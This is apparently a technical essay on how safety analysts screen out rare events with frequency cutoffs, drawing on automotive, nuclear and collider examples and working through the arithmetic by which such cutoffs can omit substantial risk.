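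| Exposure class | How often drivers meet the situation | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | On almost every drive | D |
| E3 | Once a month or more, for an average driver | C |
| E2 | A few times a year, for most drivers | B |
| E1 | Less than once a year, for most drivers | A |
| E0 | "Incredible", with no figure | None |

Analysts may assign E0 to a suggested situation that they consider incredible. They must record why, and then need not explore it further. ISO's examples are an aeroplane landing on a highway and natural disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes and forest fires.

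Forest fires are an odd choice because people escape them by car. In November 2018, thousands of residents drove out of Paradise, California, through smoke and flames. If heat could make a car's electronics cut the engine, every car on the road would face the same danger at once. The table would let an analyst put this situation in E1 instead, because E1 has no lower limit.

The exemption covers only hazards that arise exclusively in E0 situations. An unexpected engine shutdown would not be exempt, because it is also dangerous on an ordinary highway, and the highway case would determine the safety level.

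ISO also restricts how analysts can lower the exposure class. They may not count a situation as rarer because few vehicles carry the system, or split one situation into so many variants that each looks rare. If there is reasonable doubt about a class, they choose the higher one.

On the other hand, they may combine several unlikely conditions to argue that a deadly, uncontrollable event needs only ordinary quality management. One of ISO's examples is a live high-voltage system after a crash that sets off the airbag, leaves the car partly in water and exposes the wiring. Each condition may be rare, but a car that runs off the road into a river could meet all of them at once.

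### "Beyond extremely unlikely"

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) runs nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites. For accidents at its facilities other than reactors, DOE (2014) has four frequency classes:

- anticipated: above 10⁻² per year
- unlikely: 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²
- extremely unlikely: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴
- beyond extremely unlikely: below 10⁻⁶

A risk matrix in DOE (2005) puts a high-consequence accident in class II if it is extremely unlikely and in class III if it is beyond extremely unlikely. Events in classes I and II need safety controls, while those in classes III and IV need no additional ones, according to a later DOE handbook quoted in *8 GeV Line Risk Tables* from Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory. So revising an estimate from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year could remove the need for controls, although few accident estimates are accurate enough to distinguish the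 two.

In *A DOE-STD-3009 Hazard and Accident Analysis Methodology for Non-reactor Nuclear Facilities*, Mahn and Walker set out to use general likelihood data to screen out "potentially incredible events" below 10⁻⁶. The 2014 version of DOE-STD-3009 forbids using 10⁻⁶ as an absolute cutoff for physically possible accidents that start inside a facility, such as a "red oil" explosion. These explosions can happen when the solvent used to separate plutonium overheats in contact with nitric acid. One wrecked part of a Russian plant at Tomsk in 1993.

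DOE allows a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, conservatively calculated, for external accidents that people cause. An earlier standard on aircraft crashes, DOE (1996), describes this value as a "unique case" that follows NRC precedent. According to DOE (2026), existing facilities do not have to adopt the 2014 standard, and many still use the 1994 edition.

### A rule that forbids the analysis

The rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, require analysts to exclude very rare events rather than just allowing them to. The Department of Energy (DOE) has to model how much radiation would reach people after the repository closes. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, DOE's assessments "shall not include consideration of" events with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. A parallel environmental rule in the Code of Federal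 Regulations (2013) has the same limit.

An earlier version of the NRC's rule, *Limits on performance assessments*, set the limit at one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁸ per year. That limit is reasonable for a 10,000-year period, because an excluded event would almost certainly not happen in that time. But DOE must now also project doses for up to a million years, using the same limit. Over a million years, an event with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year has a 1% chance of happening.

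DOE estimated the frequency of magma reaching the repository at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per year, just above the limit. These events were one of the largest contributors to the dose calculated in its 2008 licence application. If the estimate had been half as high, the rule would have forbidden DOE to include them in the calculation.

The limit is 10⁻⁵ per year for two other assessments, which cover groundwater and people drilling into the repository. An event just below that limit has nearly a 10% chance of happening in 10,000 years. DOE therefore includes the magma when it calculates the dose to a person living nearby, but not when it assesses the groundwater.

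A fixed limit prevents endless argument in a licensing hearing over rare events such as meteorite impacts. A rule that merely allowed DOE to leave such events out would have done the same.

### Three claims behind one word

Someone who labels an event "incredible" may mean that it is physically impossible, that its estimated frequency is very low, or that nobody doing the analysis can imagine how it would happen, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

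To claim that an event is impossible, an analyst needs an argument from physics, such as that a tank cannot spill more liquid than it holds. Under DOE's 2014 standard, analysts can make such arguments, but not ones that rely on the facility's own safety features or procedures. For example, an analyst cannot cite a cooling system that keeps the solvent below the dangerous temperature as proof that a red oil explosion is impossible, since the system may fail.

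A claim that an event is rare needs support from records or a model, and an estimate of how wrong they might be. This applies to placing an event below the repository limit or in DOE's lowest frequency class. An event estimated at 10⁻⁸ per year is still possible, and a better estimate may put it above the cutoff.

The claim that nobody can imagine an event mainly reflects the analysts' own experience, and a visitor from another plant who has seen the event happen can easily refute it. ISO's E0 class is less prone to this mistake because somebody has to suggest a situation before the team can place it in E0, though the team may still be wrong to dismiss it.

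DOE has a more careful test for accidents that seem to require absurd behaviour. Analysts may exclude a sequence of many unlikely human actions if people would have no reason or motive for them. They must consider a wide range of motives short of intent to cause harm, and they cannot exclude a sequence that has already happened at any nuclear facility of this type. Motives matter because one motive can explain many actions. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators disabled several protections because they were trying to complete a test. To someone who did not know this, their actions would look like a string of independent errors.

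A matrix has one row for all three claims, so unless the team records which one it is making, a later reviewer cannot tell what evidence would overturn it.

### Components whose failure must be incredible

British nuclear engineers use the phrase "incredibility of failure" for components such as the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* warns that a burst vessel could easily cause an accident as severe as Chernobyl if nothing limited the effects. Designers cannot provide a backup vessel, so they argue that the vessel will not burst.

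Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not encourage this argument. Its guide for inspectors, *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), reserves it for cases where the consequences of failure are unacceptable or where the owner cannot show that they are acceptable. The claim carries "a high burden of proof", and owners may not use it to avoid studying the consequences. Calling a hazard incredible therefore adds to the work for a British reactor vessel, whereas it reduces the work in IEC's matrix.

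The owner has to show that the vessel is as free of defects as possible and that it could tolerate any that remain. Following the design code is the minimum. The evidence includes tests of the steel and welds, inspections during manufacture and in service, monitoring for damage such as embrittlement by radiation, and reviews of experience at other plants. The owner must also show that the inspection methods work. If inspectors can reliably find a 10 mm crack, and it could grow to 12 mm in service, ONR's target is for the vessel to tolerate a crack of at least 24 mm at the end of its life.

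ONR also limits the vessel failure rates that owners can claim. It does not consider rates much lower than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per vessel-year plausible, and it accepts that the evidence cannot formally prove even rates in that range. No reactor vessel has ever burst, but the world's reactors have not operated long enough for that record alone to show that the rate is anywhere near that low.

#### Several arguments in place of several barriers

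Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues (2001), in *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases*, define an incredible failure as one with a frequency below 10⁻⁷ per year. The record of conventional pressure vessels demonstrates a frequency of only 10⁻⁵ per year. To justify claiming the lower frequency, they recommend a safety case with several "legs", each a different kind of argument. One leg might rely on the quality of manufacture and another on the vessel's tolerance of cracks. *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components* describes British designers still applying this advice almost 15 years later.

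Bullough and colleagues suggest scoring each leg and adding the scores. A total above seven corresponds to a frequency below 10⁻⁷, so adding scores appears equivalent to multiplying probabilities. This works only if the legs are independent. Suppose three legs score 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 8. If one false record of the steel's composition could invalidate both of the stronger legs, they should together score only 3. The total then falls to 5, which corresponds to 10⁻⁵, no better than a conventional vessel. ONR therefore tells inspectors to look for anything that could affect more than one argument.

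#### What inspectors have found

The metallurgist Alan Cottrell, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, warned in the 1970s that a reactor vessel might break suddenly from a crack that inspectors had missed. Expert groups responded by recommending stricter manufacture and inspection, and the builders of Sizewell B, Britain's first civil pressurized water reactor, based their safety case on these measures. The guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes three later cases relevant to the dispute.

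Inspectors found hydrogen flaws in the vessels of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, many years after manufacture. The original inspections should have detected and reported the flaws, and nobody has explained why they did not. The Belgian regulator concluded that the vessels could tolerate the flaws and let the reactors keep operating.

Tests on a steel forging similar to those in the reactor vessel at Flamanville 3 in France found about 0.30% carbon in one region, where the specification allowed 0.22%. Samples from that region absorbed an average of 52 joules in an impact test, below the required 80. The reactor vessel's head and bottom had a similar pattern of carbon. The French regulator accepted the bottom, subject to further inspection, but allowed the head to be used only temporarily.

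In 1996, inspectors at Sizewell A, an older British plant, found cracks up to 25 mm deep and 4.4 metres long in its boilers, whose steel shells were 57 mm thick. The cracks probably formed during heat treatment when the boilers were built in the early 1960s.

None of these components burst, which supports the engineers who rely on tolerance of defects. But in all three cases the manufacturing controls had failed, as Cottrell's warning would suggest, and people discovered the failures only by examining steel that was supposed to be sound. At Sizewell A, the inspectors began with the lengthwise welds, where they thought cracks most likely, and found only minor defects, while the extensive cracking was in the welds around the shells.

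## How cutoffs lose risk: the arithmetic

A frequency cutoff can leave a lot of risk out of a safety analysis even when every estimate is right. Errors in the estimates add to the problem. The cracks at Sizewell A, for example, were far worse than engineers had assumed. Several common errors make a rare event look rarer than it is.

### Many small omissions

If an analyst drops N events, each with a frequency below a cutoff k, their combined frequency can be anything up to N × k, and there is no limit on N.

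Suppose analysts screen out 300 hazards at a reactor, each of which would cause core damage with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. Each is below the ASAMPSA_E project's cutoff of 10⁻⁷. Together they come to

300 × 5 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) found that many countries use 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year as a benchmark for core damage. The omitted hazards would exceed that benchmark on their own. If the modelled accidents add up to 8 × 10⁻⁶, the plant appears to meet the benchmark, although its actual core damage frequency is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

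An analysis could drop 300 hazards if it also counts hazards that occur together, as when a storm brings heavy rain and a dam upstream fails. The Belgian analysts started with 97 hazards, which make 4,656 pairs, though they ruled out many of the 97 as harmless or impossible at their sites. Most dropped hazards are probably well below the cutoff, which would make the total smaller. If the 300 frequencies were spread evenly over the six factors of ten below 10⁻⁷, the total would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a seventh of the first figure. That is still twice what the American standard allows a single screened-out hazard to contribute.

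The remedy is to limit the total across all screened-out hazards. Analysts of fires inside nuclear plants can set one limit for all the screened-out rooms combined and another, at least ten times lower, for each room. They also include the estimated risk of the screened-out rooms in the final result. With a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the total, the analysts in the example could drop only 20 of their 300 hazards. They would have to model the other 280 or find better evidence that some are rarer than estimated.

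In Canada, according to Gordon and colleagues, the frequencies of all event sequences that could lead to a large release from a new reactor must together stay below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The IAEA likewise says that checking a plant against a safety goal often requires a full-scope assessment, which adds up the risk from every source. But a hazard that analysts exclude without estimating its risk adds zero to the sum, as tsunamis did at Fukushima.

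### One event described as several

Suppose a reactor has six identical coolant pipes, any of which would have the same effect if it broke. Each pipe breaks with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year, so the frequency of a break in any of the six is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, just above NEI's lowest cutoff of 5 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst who lists the pipes separately compares each 10⁻⁷ with the cutoff and drops all six, although the plant is the same. Two groups of three pipes, at 3 × 10⁻⁷ each, would also fall below the cutoff.

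Dividing an event with frequency F into more than F/k equal parts puts each part below a cutoff k. Natural hazards are especially easy to divide because they come in a continuous range of sizes. In Frazer-Nash Consultancy's flood model, floods above 10 metres had a frequency of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year and always damaged the core. If the modellers had split them into three equally likely bands, each band would have contributed less than 10⁻⁶ per year.

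In a real example, Fiely and colleagues divided meteorites into 17 size classes and estimated how often each would damage a given site. Sixteen of the classes have frequencies below 10⁻⁸ per year, the cutoff for a very safe reactor, but those frequencies add up to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The researchers compared the total with the cutoff, so they kept the hazard in the analysis.

Grouping rules prevent most splitting. *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events* (Fleming, Wallace and Afzali, 2018) describes the rule behind NEI's method. Analysts put sequences in the same family if the sequences have similar initiating events, threaten the same safety functions, and lead to a similar plant response and, if radioactive material escapes, a similar release. The six pipe breaks would form one family and stay above the cutoff. ISO's ban on splitting a driving situation into many rare variants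 has the same purpose.

Grouping still requires an analyst to judge which sequences are similar. If a family is too broad, one severe sequence can be overlooked among many mild ones, unless the analyst assigns the worst member's consequences to the whole family.

NEI's method also limits the plant's total risk, which avoids both problems because the total is the same however the analyst divides it. Philosophers who defend ignoring small probabilities face the splitting problem too, but they have no comparable total to limit.

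### Per hour, per reactor, per fleet

A frequency has a unit, and people often drop it when they quote the number. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a machine that runs continuously and fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour has a yearly frequency of

10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴

or about once in 1,100 years. Someone who mistook the hourly rate for a yearly one would screen the failure out under a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year, when its frequency is almost 900 times the cutoff.

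The number of machines matters as much. With 1,000 machines in use, the expected number of failures is 0.88 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 58%. Over 20 years, the owners should expect about 17 failures.

The same multiplication applies to reactors, although the numbers look safer. An accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year has a 1.6% chance of happening somewhere if 400 reactors run for 40 years. A national regulator with a fixed cutoff per reactor therefore accepts more omitted risk with each new reactor.

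Gordon and colleagues report that South Korea limits a neighbour's yearly risk of early death to 5 × 10⁻⁷ but calculates that risk separately for each reactor. If a site had six reactors, each exactly at the limit, a neighbour exposed equally to all of them would face a yearly risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Britain instead calculates a neighbour's risk of death for the whole site.

Some systems operate only when called upon, so analysts state their failure probability per demand. Even a very low probability per demand can add up over a year. If a valve fails once in 100,000 demands and the plant uses it 100 times a year, it fails with a frequency of 10⁻³ per year. Averages can also hide risk. In aviation, an average over all flights hides the higher risk on the few that carry a hidden fault.

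The remedy is to convert every frequency to the exposure of whoever bears the risk before comparing it with a cutoff. That exposure is one year of operation at the whole site for somebody living next to a plant, and the lifetime of every unit sold for a manufacturer deciding whether a defect needs fixing.

### Rare events with very large losses

So far the dropped events have all been about equally harmful. In many fields, rarer events are also much larger, so a frequency cutoff removes the worst losses first.

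How much this matters depends on how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose the smallest loss of interest is c₀, and losses of at least that size have a total frequency F. For larger losses, suppose the frequency of exceeding a loss c follows a power law:

G(c) = F × (c/c₀)^(−a)

Losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare if a is 2, but only ten times as rare if a is 1.

The analyst drops every loss so large that the frequency of exceeding it is below the cutoff k. Setting G(c) equal to k gives the size at which this begins:

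c\* = c₀ × (F/k)^(1/a)

The expected yearly loss from events larger than c is the integral of size times frequency. For a above 1, it equals

L(c) = [a/(a − 1)] × F × c₀ × (c/c₀)^(1−a)

The excluded share of the expected loss is L(c\*) divided by L(c₀). The constants cancel, leaving

excluded share = (c\*/c₀)^(1−a) = (k/F)^((a−1)/a)

In the example below, losses happen once a century in total and the cutoff is 10⁻⁶ per year, so k/F is 10⁻⁴. The cutoff removes one event in 10,000 in every row.

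| a | Smallest loss removed, as a multiple of c₀ | Share of expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 460 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 2,200 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 4,300 | 43% |

An analyst who knows only that the dropped events are one in 10,000 can't tell whether they account for 0.2% of the expected loss or nearly half of it. Estimating a is also difficult because few large losses have happened to provide evidence.

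When a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and losses below any cutoff contribute only a finite part of it. Real losses have a maximum, so the actual expected loss is finite, but the largest events still account for most of it. Suppose losses range from one death to 8 billion, with the same ratio of 10⁻⁴. At a = 1, each tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to the expected loss, and the cutoff removes every accident with more than 10,000 deaths. Those accidents account for about 60% of the expected loss. At a = 0.5, the cutoff removes about 90% of it.

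Exponents below 1 occur. In the formula that Fiely and colleagues use for meteorites, the frequency of objects above a given diameter is inversely proportional to that diameter raised to the power 2.354. Energy rises with the cube of the diameter if speed and density stay the same, so the exponent for energy is 2.354 ÷ 3, or about 0.78. Most of the expected energy therefore comes from the largest and rarest objects, although harm to people is not proportional to energy, and the number of people harmed cannot exceed the world's population.

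For their largest size class, above 1.5 km, the result also depends heavily on the assumed damage. An object this large hits the Earth about once in 1.4 million years. Fiely and colleagues assumed that it would devastate everything within 1,350 km, which gives a damage frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per year at any one site. They note that this may be optimistic, because the effects would reach the whole planet. If every site counted as damaged, the frequency would be 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year, about twelve times the total for the other 16 classes.

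#### Cutoffs that tighten as consequences grow

Some acceptance limits already tighten as harm increases. Gordon and colleagues list a Dutch limit of 10⁻³/n² per year on the frequency of an accident that kills n people, for n above 10. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per year for an accident that kills 100 people and 10⁻⁹ per year for one that kills 1,000. In Britain, the highest accident frequency that the regulator normally expects of a new facility falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in the dose to people off site.

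A screening cutoff could work the same way. Suppose it is k for the smallest losses and falls in inverse proportion to size, so that it is k/10 for a loss ten times as large. In the power-law model, the excluded share of the expected loss is then k/F for every a above 1. If k/F is again 10⁻⁴, the analyst excludes 0.01% of the expected loss whether a is 2 or 1.1. When a is 1 or less, no loss is rare enough to be excluded.

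The drawback is that analysts must estimate the consequences before screening, which is some of the work that screening is supposed to save, though a rough upper bound is often enough. The harder problem is that the permitted frequencies soon become extremely small. Extended to a million deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and nobody can show by counting that an event is that rare.

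### Failures that happen together

Analysts calculate most very small frequencies by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. If the plant needs the pumps once in ten years, the frequency of losing both is 10⁻⁷ per year, which is below many cutoffs.

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of lubricant. Engineers call this fraction beta, β. With p as the failure probability of one pump, the probability that both fail is

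βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

The first term covers the shared cause and the second covers separate failures. The frequency rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, 51 times the original estimate. The error grows if the designer adds more pumps of the same kind and the shared cause disables all of them.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% shared cause |
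|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The third and fourth pumps greatly reduce the calculated chance of failure but barely reduce the actual one. Analysts usually correct for this by including a shared-cause term, with β estimated from records of similar equipment. The records are often sparse, but a rough value is much better than none. Even a β of 1% makes the failure of both pumps eleven times as likely as it would be if they failed independently.

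Natural hazards can depend on each other too. Suppose a severe storm and a dam failure each happen once in 1,000 years and each last a day. If they were independent, they would overlap with a frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year, and an analyst could reasonably ignore the pair. But if one severe storm in ten causes the dam to fail, the frequency is 10⁻⁴ per year.

Truncation can remove combinations of related errors before analysts check them for dependence. For example, misreading a gauge may lead an operator to make two mistakes in a row. If the model treats the mistakes as independent, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, the product may fall below the truncation limit, and the program discards the combination. To find these cases, analysts can run the model once with every human error probability set very high, such as 0.9. Combinations of several errors then move to the top of the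 list, and analysts can check each for a shared cause.

### The median and the mean

An estimate of a rare event's frequency usually has a wide range. Analysts often describe this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail.

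Suppose the median is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year and the 95th percentile is 30 times higher, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The spread of the bell curve, σ, is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by 1.645, the number of standard deviations between the median and the 95th percentile:

σ = ln(30)/1.645 ≈ 2.07

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ × 8.5 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷

With a cutoff of 10⁻⁷, an analyst who uses the median drops the event and one who uses the mean keeps it.

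| 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Mean, if the median is 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 30 | 8.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 50 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The mean is the right figure for adding up risk because it equals the expected number of events per year and, unlike the median, can be summed across hazards. If each of the 300 hazards in the first example had this distribution, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁸, their expected total would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, instead of the 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ obtained by adding the medians.

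The mean depends on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about, which is a reasonable objection to using it. In the example with a ratio of 30, the highest 5% of possible frequencies account for about two-thirds of the mean, and there is an 85% chance that the true frequency is below the mean. An expert who slightly widens the range can therefore move an event across the cutoff. But this is a reason to examine the upper tail more closely rather than use the median, which leaves that tail out.

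Comparing a 95% upper bound with the cutoff, as DG-1454 does, is usually stricter than comparing the mean. But if the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so using the mean is stricter.

### Errors in the argument itself

A distribution covers only the uncertainties the analyst has thought of. The whole argument may also be wrong because of a mistaken theory, a missing mechanism or a calculation error.

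Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what this means for very small probabilities. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A report that calculates a probability for X has really calculated P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

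Suppose a report finds a probability of one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and even then the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more impressive calculation would not help. If the report had found 10⁻¹², the answer would still be 10⁻⁶.

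The correction hardly matters for an ordinary risk. If the report had found a probability of 10%, the same doubts would lower the overall probability only to 9.99%. Doubt about an argument could move an estimate either way, but an estimate already close to zero can barely fall.

#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use retractions as evidence of how often scientific arguments are unsound. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical model suggests that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so these figures probably understate the error rate, although errors may be less common in physics than in medicine.

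They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three, so that analysts can check each one:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which also heats the planet.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
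- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The probability that the argument is sound is roughly the product of the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. If each is 99.9%, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being unsound.

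#### The collider example

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics had feared that collisions might create a black hole that would consume the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself.

The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider produces, without destroying them. One influential analysis used this record to put the probability of disaster from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say that this would easily overshadow the estimate, which is true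 if the probability of disaster given an error is more than about 1 in 1.5 million.

After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, which was lower than the figure from the flawed argument. This suggests that a flaw in a safety argument need not mean there is much danger.

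*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* identifies a different weakness in the evidence from the Moon. If a strangelet disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the probability of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number under the most conservative assumptions of RHIC's safety review would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's existence therefore rules out a high probability of disaster, but not a small one that would still be unacceptable with the whole planet at stake.

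For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a tolerable death toll. Suppose society accepts 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster in that case must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

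Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Under the formula, the difference between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴⁰ matters only if the argument's chance of being wrong is also extremely small.

#### Are the added terms only guesses?

One objection is that the formula replaces a calculated number with two invented ones. The table shows how much the result depends on those two numbers when the report's own figure is 10⁻⁹.

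| Chance that the argument is unsound | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

Ord and colleagues concede that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" of the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A physicist who thinks a dangerous black hole highly implausible on general grounds can choose the last row and keep the original figure. The formula can't refute this physicist, but it does imply that anyone who accepts 10⁻⁹ must also believe that the product of the two added terms is no larger than about 10⁻⁹, which needs its own defence.

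The objection is weaker where there is a record to fall back on. British engineers may claim that a reactor vessel bursts less than once in 10⁸ years because of its special steel and inspections. If that argument fails, the vessel may be no better than a conventional one, and the record for those supports about 10⁻⁵ per year. With a 1% chance that the argument fails, the overall frequency is

(10⁻⁸ × 0.99) + (10⁻⁵ × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year

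Here only the 1% is a guess, and engineers can partly check it against how often inspections have missed defects. No such record exists for a collider that reaches new energies.

Another worry is that the argument proves too much, since nobody can entirely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that a reader should therefore take reports at face value, the estimate in their first example rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

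The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, both will be unsound one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when both are unsound, the added term falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. The LHC's black hole study uses three arguments. The first is that black holes small enough for the collider to make should evaporate. If they did not, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have left charged ones trapped in the Earth, which has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. As with pumps, multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if no single mistake could defeat several arguments.

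Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. If a method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with the accidents that have actually occurred.

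## How estimates near the cutoff have compared with events

A plant owner can check a prediction that a pump will fail once a year by watching it for a few years, but cannot check a prediction of once in a million years that way. Operating records can put an upper limit on the frequency, and in a few cases they include an event that analysts had judged very rare or had left out.

### What a failure-free record can prove

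The 3/T bound used in earlier sections comes from a short calculation. If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

An operator needs about 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a failure rate is below aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. If one failure occurred in that time, the operator would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

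*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a record with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance if the rate were above the bound. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That claim requires a prior, an opinion about the rate before the test, and with few or no failures the answer depends heavily on which prior the analyst picks.

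Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a test shows to someone who begins with almost no opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the program will last a million essentially has to believe that it will before the test starts.

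### Three ways around the limit for software

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the main methods for NASA and concluded that none works for failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

One way to check a very low estimate of failure is to test many copies of a system at once. If a flight computer has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

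Another method is to extrapolate from the bugs programmers have already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the data and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For five similar programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

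Testers find the frequent bugs first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

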